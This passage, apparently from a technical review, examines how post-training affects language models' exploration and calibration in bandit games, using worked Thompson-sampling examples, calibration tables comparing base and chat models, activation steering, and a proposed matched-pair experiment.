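In a simple bandit, the correct probabilities can be calculated exactly. Suppose arm A has paid out on three of four pulls, arm B has paid out on one of two, and every payout rate was equally likely at the start.

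1. After three wins and a loss, the probability density of A's payout rate a is 20a³(1 − a).
2. After one win and one loss, the chance that B's payout rate is below a is 3a² − 2a³.
3. Multiplying the two and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 20 × (3/6 − 5/7 + 2/8) = 5/7.

Arm A has a 5/7 (71%) probability of being better, so Thompson sampling chooses A 71% of the time and B 29% of the time.

Now suppose that post-training sharpens these probabilities as a lower temperature would, by cubing the odds. The odds of A rise from 2.5 to 15.6, so with this record the model chooses A 94% of the time and tries B about once in 17 plays instead of twice in seven. The sharpening removes most of the exploration, even though the original probabilities matched the evidence and B is still the better arm in 29% of such games.

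Sharpening can also help if the original distribution was too flat. If a base model chose A only 55% of the time on this record, cubing its odds would raise that to 65%, closer to 71%. The effect of post-training on exploration therefore depends partly on how well the base model's choices already matched the evidence.

A model's stated confidence doesn't show whether its choices are calibrated, because the model can correctly give A a 71% chance of being better and then choose A every time. The chat models in Foster's study behaved much like this when the prompt included the probabilities.

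### A network that learns Thompson sampling

Training on prediction alone can produce choices that match the evidence. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on artificial bandit games:

1. They drew a random five-armed bandit, with each arm's average payout between 0 and 1.
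2. They generated a history of plays and rewards, choosing arms at random with varying frequencies.
3. They labelled the history with the arm that was truly best.
4. They trained the network to predict the label from the history.

They call the result a decision-pretrained transformer. It isn't explicitly trained to explore, but the worked example shows why it does. A is the correct label in five out of seven of the two-armed training games with the record above. The network therefore minimises its prediction loss by giving A a probability of 5/7, and choosing an arm at random according to the predicted probabilities is Thompson sampling.

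Lee and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the network fits its training distribution exactly and each play in a training history depends only on what the player had seen so far, not on hidden knowledge of the game. Under these conditions, it does not matter which algorithm produced the histories, as long as the algorithms cover the same possibilities.

In 200 new games, the network's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. In one test, the arms' payouts followed a hidden pattern that the player who produced the network's training data ignored. The network learned to use the pattern and had much lower regret than that player.

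These abilities depend on the training data. *In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) found that a decision-pretrained transformer's regret rose as rewards in new games became noisier. The problem was worse when training histories came from long games dominated by expert choices. A training bonus for choosing arms with hard-to-predict payouts slowed the rise, but the benefit faded when rewards became very noisy.

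### Why ordinary text falls short

A base model also learns by prediction, but ordinary web text does not meet the conditions of Lee and colleagues' proof, so the proof does not show that a base model samples in the same way. They leave the implications for existing language models to further research.

The clearest difference is that the label in a gambler's transcript is the machine the gambler played next, which need not be the best one. If 90% of gamblers stay with A after the record above, an accurate predictor gives A a probability of 90%, even though A is better in only 71% of such games. The base model would then be well calibrated to gamblers' choices but would overstate the chance that A is the better machine.

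People also know things they don't write down. Someone who writes about trying a restaurant may already have heard that it was good, so the visit itself is evidence that the restaurant is good. A base model that has learned this could treat its own earlier choice of J in a transcript as evidence that J pays well, and become more confident in J without seeing another payout. Training on histories in which choices depend only on observed results prevents this mistake. When Lee and colleagues mixed in expert plays, which break this condition, the network behaved more like a cautious algorithm that avoids arms with little data.

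Finally, the proof assumes training on many games that resemble the test games, with a reward recorded after every action, and little ordinary text has this form.

Base models may still be able to match their choices to the evidence, partly because their training labels don't have to be perfect. In navigation tasks, Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal actions used as labels with those of another trained agent, and performance fell only slightly. But that agent had practised each task for 1,000 episodes, and most people whose choices appear in web text haven't practised that much.

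### Calibration on factual questions

Unlike pretraining, reward training can favour certainty even when the answer is uncertain. In the example above, a model minimises its expected prediction loss by giving A a probability of 71%. If it instead receives a reward of 1 for naming the better arm, always naming A yields 0.71 on average, while naming A 71% of the time yields (5/7)² + (2/7)² = 0.59.

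In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) base a theory of calibration on the prediction loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of two-option questions but gets only 60% right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds such easy improvements, provided the model can predict what it is likely to answer before it starts writing, and they support this with partial proofs and experiments.

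One study tested calibration by sampling 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. It grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including small ones. Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

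In one comparison of Mistral 7B models, the base model and the SFT version were much better calibrated than the version that had gone through SFT and then DPO. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

Chat templates could explain some of the gap between base and chat models, so *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested each chat model with and without one. The tests used six matched pairs of models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE of the models' token probabilities.

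| Model | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

About five-sixths of the average increase remains when the chat models receive plain text, so most of it comes from the weights. The chat models were also more accurate than the base models, by about five percentage points on average with the template, but their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model got 58% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.42, about what a model would have if it were certain of every answer. (This reading assumes that the ECE covers only each model's top answer, which fits the numbers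 better than the paper's description of scoring all four options.)

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training made calibration worse, including *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023).

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were better calibrated than their chat versions when writing free-form answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. Every post-training stage of OLMo 2, including SFT, was worse calibrated than the base model. This is less favourable to SFT than the Mistral result, perhaps because Tan and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability of the answer's tokens, which depends on wording as well as meaning.

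Each base model then scored its chat version's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.17 to 0.03. On SQuAD, another question set, the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30, which is still high. Base models are usually better calibrated than their chat versions, but they are not always well calibrated.

### Confidence stated in words

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the models each of the four options in turn as a proposed answer and asked for their confidence in it as a percentage. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat models with their templates. Three of the four proposed answers to each question were wrong, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is shown does badly on this test.

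Chat models rated their confidence in an answer 18 percentage points higher on average when it appeared in the assistant's message than when the same answer appeared in the user's. A bandit prompt that presents past choices as the assistant's messages might therefore raise a chat model's confidence in those choices, although this experiment tested only factual questions.

A chat model's stated confidence can still be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Tan and colleagues tested both on three chat models and five question sets, and the stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of the 15 combinations.

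### Calibration after reasoning

The advantage of base models is less clear when models reason before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning. Their most common answer on the easier problems was almost always right but appeared in too few of the samples. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on easier problems and overconfident on harder ones. This is consistent with the theory, because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

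Reinforcement learning on maths seems to make models more overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that RLVR raises models' confidence and worsens existing overconfidence. The models it calls "base" already had ECEs above 0.3, but "base" may mean only that they had not yet undergone RLVR. *RL-ARC* (2026) notes that training directly for calibration often reduces accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that calibration is also difficult because models start out using a narrow range of confidence statements, so reinforcement learning samples few alternatives. Its remedy is to teach a wider range through SFT first.

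A base model's probabilities may also be a poor guide to whether a reasoning model's answers are correct. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this on five Qwen3 models and found that these probabilities were a worse guide than how often the reasoning model's own repeated answers agreed. One likely reason is that long written reasoning is unlike the text the base model would produce.

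### Confidence in a changing bandit game

One result from CogBench, the collection of psychology tests described in the last section, seems to contradict the others. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that, across 35 models, RLHF was associated with better metacognition, the ability to judge one's own choices (regression coefficient 0.461 ± 0.15).

The measure comes from a "restless" bandit, in which the better arm changes. One machine pays 60 dollars on average and the other pays 40, and they swap every 18 to 22 rounds. A game lasts about 80 rounds. After each choice, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 1 that it chose the better machine. The score is

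QSR = 1 − (accuracy − scaled confidence)²,

where accuracy is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The scaling stretches each model's ratings so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a model's ratings run from 0.80 to 0.95, a rating of 0.90 becomes 0.67. It then scores 0.89 if the choice was correct and 0.56 if it was wrong.

This scaling removes the effect of general overconfidence, which most of the ECE results above detect. A model that never reports confidence below 0.80 can get the same score as one that uses the whole scale. A chat model could therefore have both a higher ECE and a higher metacognition score than its base model.

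The score also rises when a model plays better. A player that gives its highest rating in nearly every round scores about 0.9 if it is right 90% of the time and about 0.6 if it is right 60% of the time, even though in both cases it can't tell its good choices from its bad ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the models that did well in this game also showed some metacognition. Of the seven models they discuss in detail, only GPT-4 and Claude-1 did well.

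Both of those models had received feedback training, and Claude-1's used feedback from AI. Five of the six commercial models in the study, which include its most capable ones, had also received feedback training. Most of the open models, largely variants of Llama 2, had not. The regression accounts for model size and for which models share a base, but size is only a rough guide to capability.

The matched pairs of Llama 2 would give a fairer test, but the paper bases its conclusion on the regression over all the models.

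### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from using it, as Harris and Slivkins did, but within a single game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some unavailable in each round. The player then names the biased button, and only that final answer counts.

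The best possible player succeeds in 67.8% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%. In eight models tested with both less and more reasoning, extra reasoning reduced losses from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points but reduced losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several reasoning models used evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at collecting it.

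Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. After 15 rounds, the button it named had, on average, a 52% chance of being the biased one, given the evidence it had collected. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%. These results do not compare base models with chat models, because Guiomar and colleagues use "base" for models that had to answer in a single token.

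The best strategy in this game is to always press the available button that is most likely to be biased. Thompson sampling is suboptimal here because it would sometimes press a different button.

To describe how players turn beliefs into final answers, Guiomar and colleagues fit a model with a sharpness parameter. For a player with perfect memory and no bias towards particular buttons, the probability of naming a button is proportional to

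(probability that it is the biased button)^κ.

A κ of 1 means the player's answers match the evidence, and a κ of 3 cubes the odds, as in the worked example. Fitting κ to a base model and its chat version on the same bandit histories would show directly whether post-training had pushed κ above 1 in a model that already matched the evidence, or raised it towards 1 in a model whose answers were too flat.

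## Whether less varied output means less exploration

Post-training could make a language model explore less simply by making its output less varied. This explanation has four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Post-training lowers the entropy of the text a model writes. Showing this takes matched pairs tested in the same format.
2. The narrowing extends to the model's choices between arms. This takes both models' action distributions after the same histories.
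3. The model therefore tries apparently worse arms less often. This takes a count of how often each model goes back to an arm it has neglected.
4. Fewer of these trials mean more regret. This takes games long enough for a missed arm to cost more than the trials would have.

There is strong evidence that chat models write less varied text than their base models, and their moves in rock-paper-scissors are also easier to predict. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. Nearly all the experiments in this section used chat models only, so they can test whether one step leads to the next but not whether post-training causes the first.

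### The cost of too little noise and too much

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and a greedy player pulls each once. In 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games, only the worse arm gives a reward. The player then falls into the greedy trap from the opening section and never returns to the better arm. The expected loss is 0.2 in each of the next 98 rounds, or 19.6 in each of these games and 3.1 averaged over all games.

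Greedy play can also fail when neither arm gives a reward at first, which happens in 24% of games. A player who breaks ties at random then commits to whichever arm gives a reward first, and 40% of the time that is the worse arm. These wrong commitments add about 1.9 to the average loss.

A second player knows which arm is better but picks the other one 10% of the time. Over 100 rounds, it loses an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units of reward and learns nothing useful from those picks.

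The table compares these losses with those of a player whose error rate falls over time.

| Player | Loss over 100 rounds | Loss over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, counting only the 16% of games above | 3.1 | 31.9 |
| Knows the better arm, errs 10% of the time | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Knows the better arm, errs with probability 1/t in round t | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Players lose reward in proportion to time both when their choices have no noise and when the noise stays constant. *When Greedy Wins* makes the same point about players who choose at random in a fixed share of rounds. A real player doesn't know which arm is better and needs to try both early on to find out, but has to explore less often as evidence accumulates.

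Making choices less varied can help or hurt. A player who always splits its choices 60/40 loses at least 8 units of reward over 100 rounds, even if it always favours the better arm. Greedy choice loses less than that. Moving to a 99/1 split in favour of the better arm would remove most of the loss.

But it would also remove a way to recover from early mistakes. A 60/40 player that has wrongly given up on the better arm tries it again after 2.5 rounds on average. One more pull is often enough to correct the mistake, because 60% of the time it gives a reward, which raises that arm's average from 0 to 0.5. A 99/1 player takes 100 rounds on average to try the arm again, and in 37% of such games it doesn't do so in the remaining 98 rounds.

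### Varied text and varied choices

A model can word its responses differently and still make the same choice. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) studied this on two-armed bandits with the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B, a chat model. The model wrote a short thought and then pressed one of two buttons. In each round, the researchers sampled 25 complete responses and counted how often the model chose each button, so they measured the entropy of its actions rather than its tokens.

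In the three games, the two arms had average payouts of 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or 100 and 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The action entropy fell quickly in all three, and the model usually settled on one arm within a few rounds. When the averages were 99 and 101, it often settled on the worse arm. A few rounds can't justify settling, because a player would need about 200 pulls of each arm before a gap of 2 was twice its standard error. Settling on one arm is a weaker sign of failure when the averages are equal, because both choices have the same expected payout.

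Rahn and colleagues then raised the temperature in the game with equal arms. The model kept committing to one arm until the temperature was too high for it to give valid answers. To see how thoughts led to actions, they took a response from an example game, cut it off after each token, and had the model complete it 20 times from each cut. In round 4, the model's choice of button became settled gradually as the thought progressed. By round 17, the choice no longer depended on how the thought continued.

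If raising the entropy of a model's tokens doesn't make it try a wider range of actions, a drop in entropy won't necessarily reduce exploration. Post-training could still reduce exploration directly, because it changes the model's weights and not just how tokens are sampled.

Zhang and colleagues also found no systematic shift in their measures of exploration when they tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 at low, default and high temperatures. They call these three "base models", but they mean chat models without a built-in thinking mode. They caution in their *Online Appendix for "Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans"* that this DeepSeek version is newer than the one in their main experiments, so the temperature results are comparable only with each other.

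This result is surprising if the models answered directly, because a higher temperature should then spread their choices more evenly across the arms. One explanation is that the models put almost all their probability on one arm each time, so temperature had little effect. Choices that look random would then come from details of the history, as with the Llama 2 chat model at temperature 0.

### Raising action entropy directly

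Rahn and colleagues' own method, entropic activation steering, changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. It has four steps:

1. Let the model play many games, and save the activations at the end of each prompt, just before it responds.
2. Estimate the action entropy for each prompt from 25 sampled responses.
3. Subtract the game's average activation from each saved activation, multiply the result by the entropy, and average over all prompts. The result is the steering vector.
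4. In new games, add this vector to the activations at one layer for every token the model writes.

Suppose a game has only two prompts, with activations z₁ and z₂ and entropies of 0.9 and 0.1 bits. The weighted sum is 0.9(z₁ − z₂)/2 + 0.1(z₂ − z₁)/2 = 0.4(z₁ − z₂). This vector points from z₂, where the model's choice was nearly certain, to z₁, where it was less certain.

Steering raised action entropy well beyond what adjusting the temperature could achieve. The model's written thoughts also expressed more uncertainty and more interest in gathering information. A steering vector from one version of the task worked in another with a different story. Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model internally represents uncertainty about its actions.

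That conclusion may be too strong. Action entropy fell quickly in these games, so the high-entropy prompts came mostly from early rounds. The vector could partly represent an early round or a short history, and either would carry over to a new story. One could test this by computing the vector from prompts of the same length that differ only in how clear the evidence is.

The method shows that action entropy can change separately from token entropy, at least in chat models. Whether the extra variety is useful depends on when it occurs. A vector of constant strength could add noise late in a game, when it is wasteful, as well as early.

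### Why a base model's choices vary

A base model's more varied output helps exploration only if the variety reflects uncertainty about the arms. The variety could have at least two other sources.

One source of variety is noise from the format. A base model's uncertainty about whether a machine's name comes next can affect the probabilities it assigns to the arms. There is no reason to expect this variety to shrink as payouts accumulate. A model that splits its choices 60/40 in round 3 and again in round 80 has the constant noise described above, which lowers its total payout.

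Varied output can also come from imitating a mixed population. Suppose half the gamblers in the training text always play machine F and half always play machine J. Before the first play, a model that predicts this text accurately gives each machine a 50% probability, which is the maximum entropy of 1 bit. After a first play of F, the player is evidently one who always plays F, so the model gives F close to 100% from then on. Its choices vary between games but not within one, and it never explores. An experimenter who measured entropy only at the first decision would wrongly conclude that the model explores.

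One way to check whether a model's varied choices reflect uncertainty is to multiply the evidence while keeping the averages the same. When one arm has paid out in three of four pulls and another in one of two, Thompson sampling chooses the first arm 71% of the time. With 30 payouts in 40 pulls against 10 in 20, it chooses the first arm about 97% of the time. The model's choices should narrow in the same way if their variety reflects uncertainty, but not if it is only format noise.

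A model's choices can also narrow over a game without any learning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* tested Gemma 2 models on ten-armed bandits, using histories generated by random play in which the last action was then repeated up to 100 more times. The 2-billion-parameter model's action entropy fell as the repetitions increased, and it chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, and its entropy rose with repetition. The small model was only copying, but its falling entropy would look like growing confidence in a good arm.

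### Less random choices with more exploration

Chat models can become less random and explore more at the same time. Zhang and colleagues found this by comparing models with people on two games. The short game has two machines whose average payouts stay fixed for 10 rounds, and the long game has four machines whose averages drift over 300 rounds. The human data came from earlier experiments with 45 and 31 people, and each model played 300 short games and 15 long ones.

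They described each player's choices with the formula

P(arm k) ∝ exp(β[Qₖ + φSₖ + ρRₖ]),

where Qₖ is the arm's estimated average payout, Sₖ is the uncertainty about that estimate, and Rₖ is 1 if the player chose the arm in the last round and 0 otherwise. A higher β means less random choices, a higher φ means more directed exploration, and ρ measures the tendency to repeat a choice. If only the payouts differ and one of two arms looks 5 points worse, a player with a β of 0.15 picks it 32% of the time and one with a β of 0.45 picks it 10% of the time.

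The table shows five chat models, each with less and more reasoning. The researchers prompted the first three either to answer without explanation or to think out loud. For the other two, they changed a built-in thinking setting.

| Player | β, short game | φ, short game | Regret, short game | Regret, long game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.21 | −0.26 | 13.5 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.29 | 0.11 | 12.7 | 2,473 |
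| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | 0.26 | −0.11 | 11.0 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 15.7 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 0.27 | −0.22 | 10.9 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 16.6 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.38 | 1.20 | 11.9 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.42 | 2.56 | 14.1 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.15 | 0.36 | 19.7 | 2,551 |
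| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 0.45 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 1,551 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 11.3 | 1,509 |

In the short game, reasoning raised both β (less random exploration) and φ (more directed exploration) in all five models. Less random choice therefore doesn't have to mean less exploration. Each comparison used the same weights with and without reasoning, so the change came from the reasoning and not from further training.

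Regret fell in all five models in the long game but rose in three of them in the short game. As in the horizon task, a short game leaves few rounds in which to use what exploration reveals. The two machines' averages differ by 11.3 points on average, so trying each machine once already adds that much regret. DeepSeek-V3's regret when answering directly was only 10.9, which suggests that in some games it never tried the second machine. Someone who studied only ten-round games could conclude that directed exploration is harmful.

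The fitted φ is an imperfect measure of directed exploration. In the long game it was negative for every language model, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a lack of effective directed exploration. But it was also about −10 for UCB, which gives unfamiliar machines an explicit bonus. In the formula, a machine's uncertainty grows the longer the player goes without choosing it, because its payout may have drifted, while UCB's bonus depends mainly on how often the player has tried it. A negative φ in this game is better read as a failure to return to machines the player hasn't chosen recently.

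The parameter φ is also unstable when choices are very random. A simulated player that ignored uncertainty and chose at random 90% of the time had a φ of 27.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated whether the noise in each model's choices shrinks as evidence accumulates. They assumed that the player adds a random amount to each arm's average and picks the highest total. The size of the random amount is proportional to 1/(n + 1)^α, where n is the number of times the player has pulled the arm. If α is 0, the noise never shrinks. At the theoretical optimum of 0.5, it falls to a quarter of its initial size after 15 pulls.

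The chat models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an α of about 0, so post-training had not removed random variation from their choices, and that variation didn't shrink with evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's α was 0.29 without thinking and 0.39 with it. Only o3-mini exceeded 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as committing too early, although their first analysis found that it used more directed exploration than people did. The second analysis has no term for directed exploration, so quick, deliberate testing may look like early commitment.

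### Training models on bandits

Bandit training can make a model greedier and lower its regret. *When Greedy Wins* trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which are chat models, in four ways on five-armed games of 50 rounds. With SFT, the models learned to copy UCB's calculations and choices. The other three methods used reinforcement learning, one rewarding the actual payout, one the true average of the chosen arm (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and one a match with UCB's choice.

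The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results in 64 games of 300 rounds. The last column gives the share of games in which the player never chose the best arm from round 150 onwards.

| Player | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Greedy rounds | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| Model before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
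| SFT on UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| RL on actual payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| RL on true averages | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| RL on matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |

The version trained with rewards for matching UCB was far greedier than the original model, meaning that it tried apparently worse arms less often. The last step of the suppression argument predicts higher regret in that case, but this version had lower regret and earned about 78 more in reward per game. The original model had spread its choices so widely that narrowing them helped.

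Some failures don't show up in the averages, however. The original model never abandoned the best arm, while the version trained to match UCB did so in six games out of 64. UCB did so in three, so the difference between UCB and the model trained to match it could be due to chance. The trained models also did badly in games where noisier payouts made the best arm harder to identify. The study measured greedy choice, not action entropy, so it doesn't show how far the models' probabilities narrowed.

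The models' written reasoning suggests why the version trained to match UCB stopped pulling some arms. It used a bonus of √(ln(n + 1)/n), where n is the number of pulls of that arm, while the study's UCB rule uses √(ln t/n), where t is the round number. Leaving out the constant that scales both bonuses, UCB's bonus for an arm with two pulls rises from 1.40 in round 50 to 1.69 in round 300. The model's bonus stays at 0.74 however long the arm goes unpulled, so it never leads the model to try that arm again.

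The reward may have encouraged this. UCB chose greedily in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model could earn most of the reward for matching UCB just by being greedy.

Before reinforcement learning on true averages, the smaller model had the opposite problem. It chose greedily in 86% of the first 50 rounds and abandoned the best arm in 12.5% of games. The training reduced these figures to 78% and 2%, and raised the share of rounds in which the model chose the best arm from 33% to 57%.

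*LLMs are Greedy Agents* also reports that reinforcement learning increased exploration. Before this training, its Gemma 2 models stopped trying new arms after about 10 rounds. In 50-round games with ten arms, the smallest model tried four arms on average and the two larger models tried 6.5. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. These models may already have had chat training before the reinforcement learning.

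The two studies are consistent if the effect of bandit rewards depends on how the model explored before training. The rewards made a model greedier when it had spread its choices too widely, and made models explore more when they had committed too early. Ordinary post-training seldom rewards choices between arms, so it lacks this correction.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested the whole chain on matched pairs. The experiment could use the Olmo 3 checkpoints and run as follows:

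1. Give every model plain-text transcripts that stop just before the name of an arm, so that temperature acts directly on the choice.
2. Measure the entropy of each model's arm probabilities on a shared set of histories, and find the temperature at which the models' average entropies match. Only the arm probabilities should count, not the whole vocabulary as in West and Potts's temperature test.
3. Let each model play the same bandits at a temperature of 1 and at the matched temperature. Draw the payouts in advance, so that the tenth pull of an arm pays the same whoever makes it.
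4. Record regret, and how often each model returns to an arm it has not played for 20 rounds.

Suppose the chat model has more regret than the base model at a temperature of 1. If flattening the chat model's probabilities until their entropy matches the base model's removes the difference, its less varied output is probably the cause. If the difference remains, the chat model is probably trying the wrong arms or trying them at the wrong times. If the chat model instead has less regret, and sharpening the base model's probabilities removes the difference, the base model's extra variety was mostly noise.

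Two models matched on average entropy can still differ in when their entropy is high. A model with 0.5 bits in every round has the same average as one that starts at 1 bit and falls steadily to 0, but only the second explores less as it learns. The experimenter should therefore report entropy and how often the model returns to neglected arms, broken down by round and by the strength of the evidence against each arm.

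The experiment needs more games than most bandit studies have used. If one model settles on the worse arm in 16% of games and another in 8%, about 250 games per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 100-round games, that is 25,000 single-token predictions per model at each temperature, which is feasible with open-weight models.

Temperature barely changed Mixtral's choices after it had written a thought, so models that reason in writing would need another method to make their choices more varied. Steering could raise their action entropy, but the experimenter would have to compute a separate steering vector for each model and check that it changed the choices without damaging the model's arithmetic.

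## How each kind of model uses past rewards and past moves

The history in a prompt can include the rewards from a player's earlier choices and, in games with an opponent, the opponent's past moves. Most of the evidence on learning from rewards comes from chat models, with a few results from models that were, or probably were, base models. A large comparison of matched pairs of base and chat models covers learning from other players' moves, but it measures how well the models predict what people do, not how well they play.

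### A learning rule for payouts

Psychologists often describe learning from payouts with a simple rule. The player keeps an expected value Q for each machine and, after each result, moves it part of the way towards the payout:

Q ← Q + α(v − Q).

Here v is the value of the payout, and the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The difference v − Q is the prediction error. If the player expects 0.5, the machine pays 1, and α is 0.2, the expectation rises to 0.6.

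In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Hayes, Yax and Palminteri fitted versions of this rule to four chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mixtral 8x7B. Their 2025 paper, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, presents a revised analysis of the same experiments.

The models played five bandit tasks that psychologists designed for people. The slot machines came in fixed pairs or groups of three, and after every choice the prompt listed the payouts of all the machines on offer, so the models had no need to explore. After 48 to 60 learning rounds, the models took a transfer test in which they chose between machines from different groups and saw no further payouts.

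In one task, the machines came in four pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. A model that has learned these averages should prefer the $33 machine to the $18 one, but a model that has learned only which machine was better in each pair would prefer the $18 machine, because it nearly always paid more than the other machine in its pair. People often make this mistake, which psychologists call relative value bias.

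The chat models also chose machines that were the better of their pair more often than average payouts justified. In 16 of the 28 possible pairings, the better machine from one pair meets the worse machine from the same pair or another. A player who always picks the higher average would choose the better machine of a pair in 10 of these 16 pairings, or 62.5%. The four models did so 72% of the time on average. When the prompt also stated how the payouts compared in each round, they did so 93% of the time, and three of the four strongly preferred the 18-dollar machine to the 33-dollar one.

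Across all five tasks, stating the comparisons raised accuracy in the learning rounds from 75% to 82% but lowered accuracy in the transfer test from 77% to 73%. The models could have avoided the bias, since every past payout was in the prompt. In earlier work, Hayes and colleagues almost eliminated the bias by telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing.

To describe the bias, they let the value of a payout combine two scales:

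v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value.

The absolute value runs from 0 for the lowest payout seen so far to 1 for the highest. The relative value uses the same scale but counts only the payouts in the current round, so with two machines it is 1 for the better payout and 0 for the worse. The average estimate of ω was 0.11 with the neutral prompt and 0.26 with the comparisons.

In the task above, an 18-dollar payout has an absolute value of (18 − 15)/(36 − 15) = 0.14 and a relative value of 1. A 21-dollar payout has an absolute value of 0.29 and a relative value of 0. With an ω of 0.11, the 18-dollar and 21-dollar machines are worth almost the same, 0.24 and 0.25. With an ω of 0.26, they are worth 0.37 and 0.21, so the player picks the 18-dollar machine even though it pays less. The player would prefer the 18-dollar machine to the 33-dollar one only if ω were above 0.42, which is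 well above the average over all models and tasks.

The models learned faster from results that supported their choices. With the neutral prompt, the average learning rate was 0.49 when the chosen machine did better than expected or the rejected one did worse, and 0.16 when the chosen machine did worse than expected or the rejected one did better.

This difference can keep a player on the wrong machine even when it sees every payout. Suppose it has settled on an arm that pays 1 in 40% of rounds and has rejected one that pays 1 in 60%. The upward and downward steps for the chosen arm balance when

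0.4 × 0.49 × (1 − Q) = 0.6 × 0.16 × Q,

which gives a Q of 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the rejected arm, although it is the better one. A chat model could therefore abandon the best arm because it discounts unwelcome results, and more exploration would not necessarily help.

A rule may fit a model's choices without describing how the model makes them. Hayes and colleagues tested their method on simulated players whose rules they knew. They identified the right rule out of eight candidates in 66% of cases, and when they chose wrongly, they nearly always chose a simpler rule. In one of the five tasks, the unequal learning rates alone could produce the relative value bias.

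### The same bias in a base model

Hayes and colleagues also ran the eight-machine task on the base version of Gemma 7B, with a prompt that stopped just before the name of the machine. With the neutral prompt, the model showed only weak signs of learning. In the transfer test, it chose the machine that had been the better of its pair 61% of the time, no more often than the payouts justified. When the prompt included the comparisons, the model learned much better and chose that machine 91% of the time.

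They conclude that the bias can arise from next-token prediction alone. That conclusion is reasonable for the prompt with comparisons, but the neutral prompt produced no bias. The comparisons also stated the ranking in words, so the base model may have followed those words rather than the dollar amounts.

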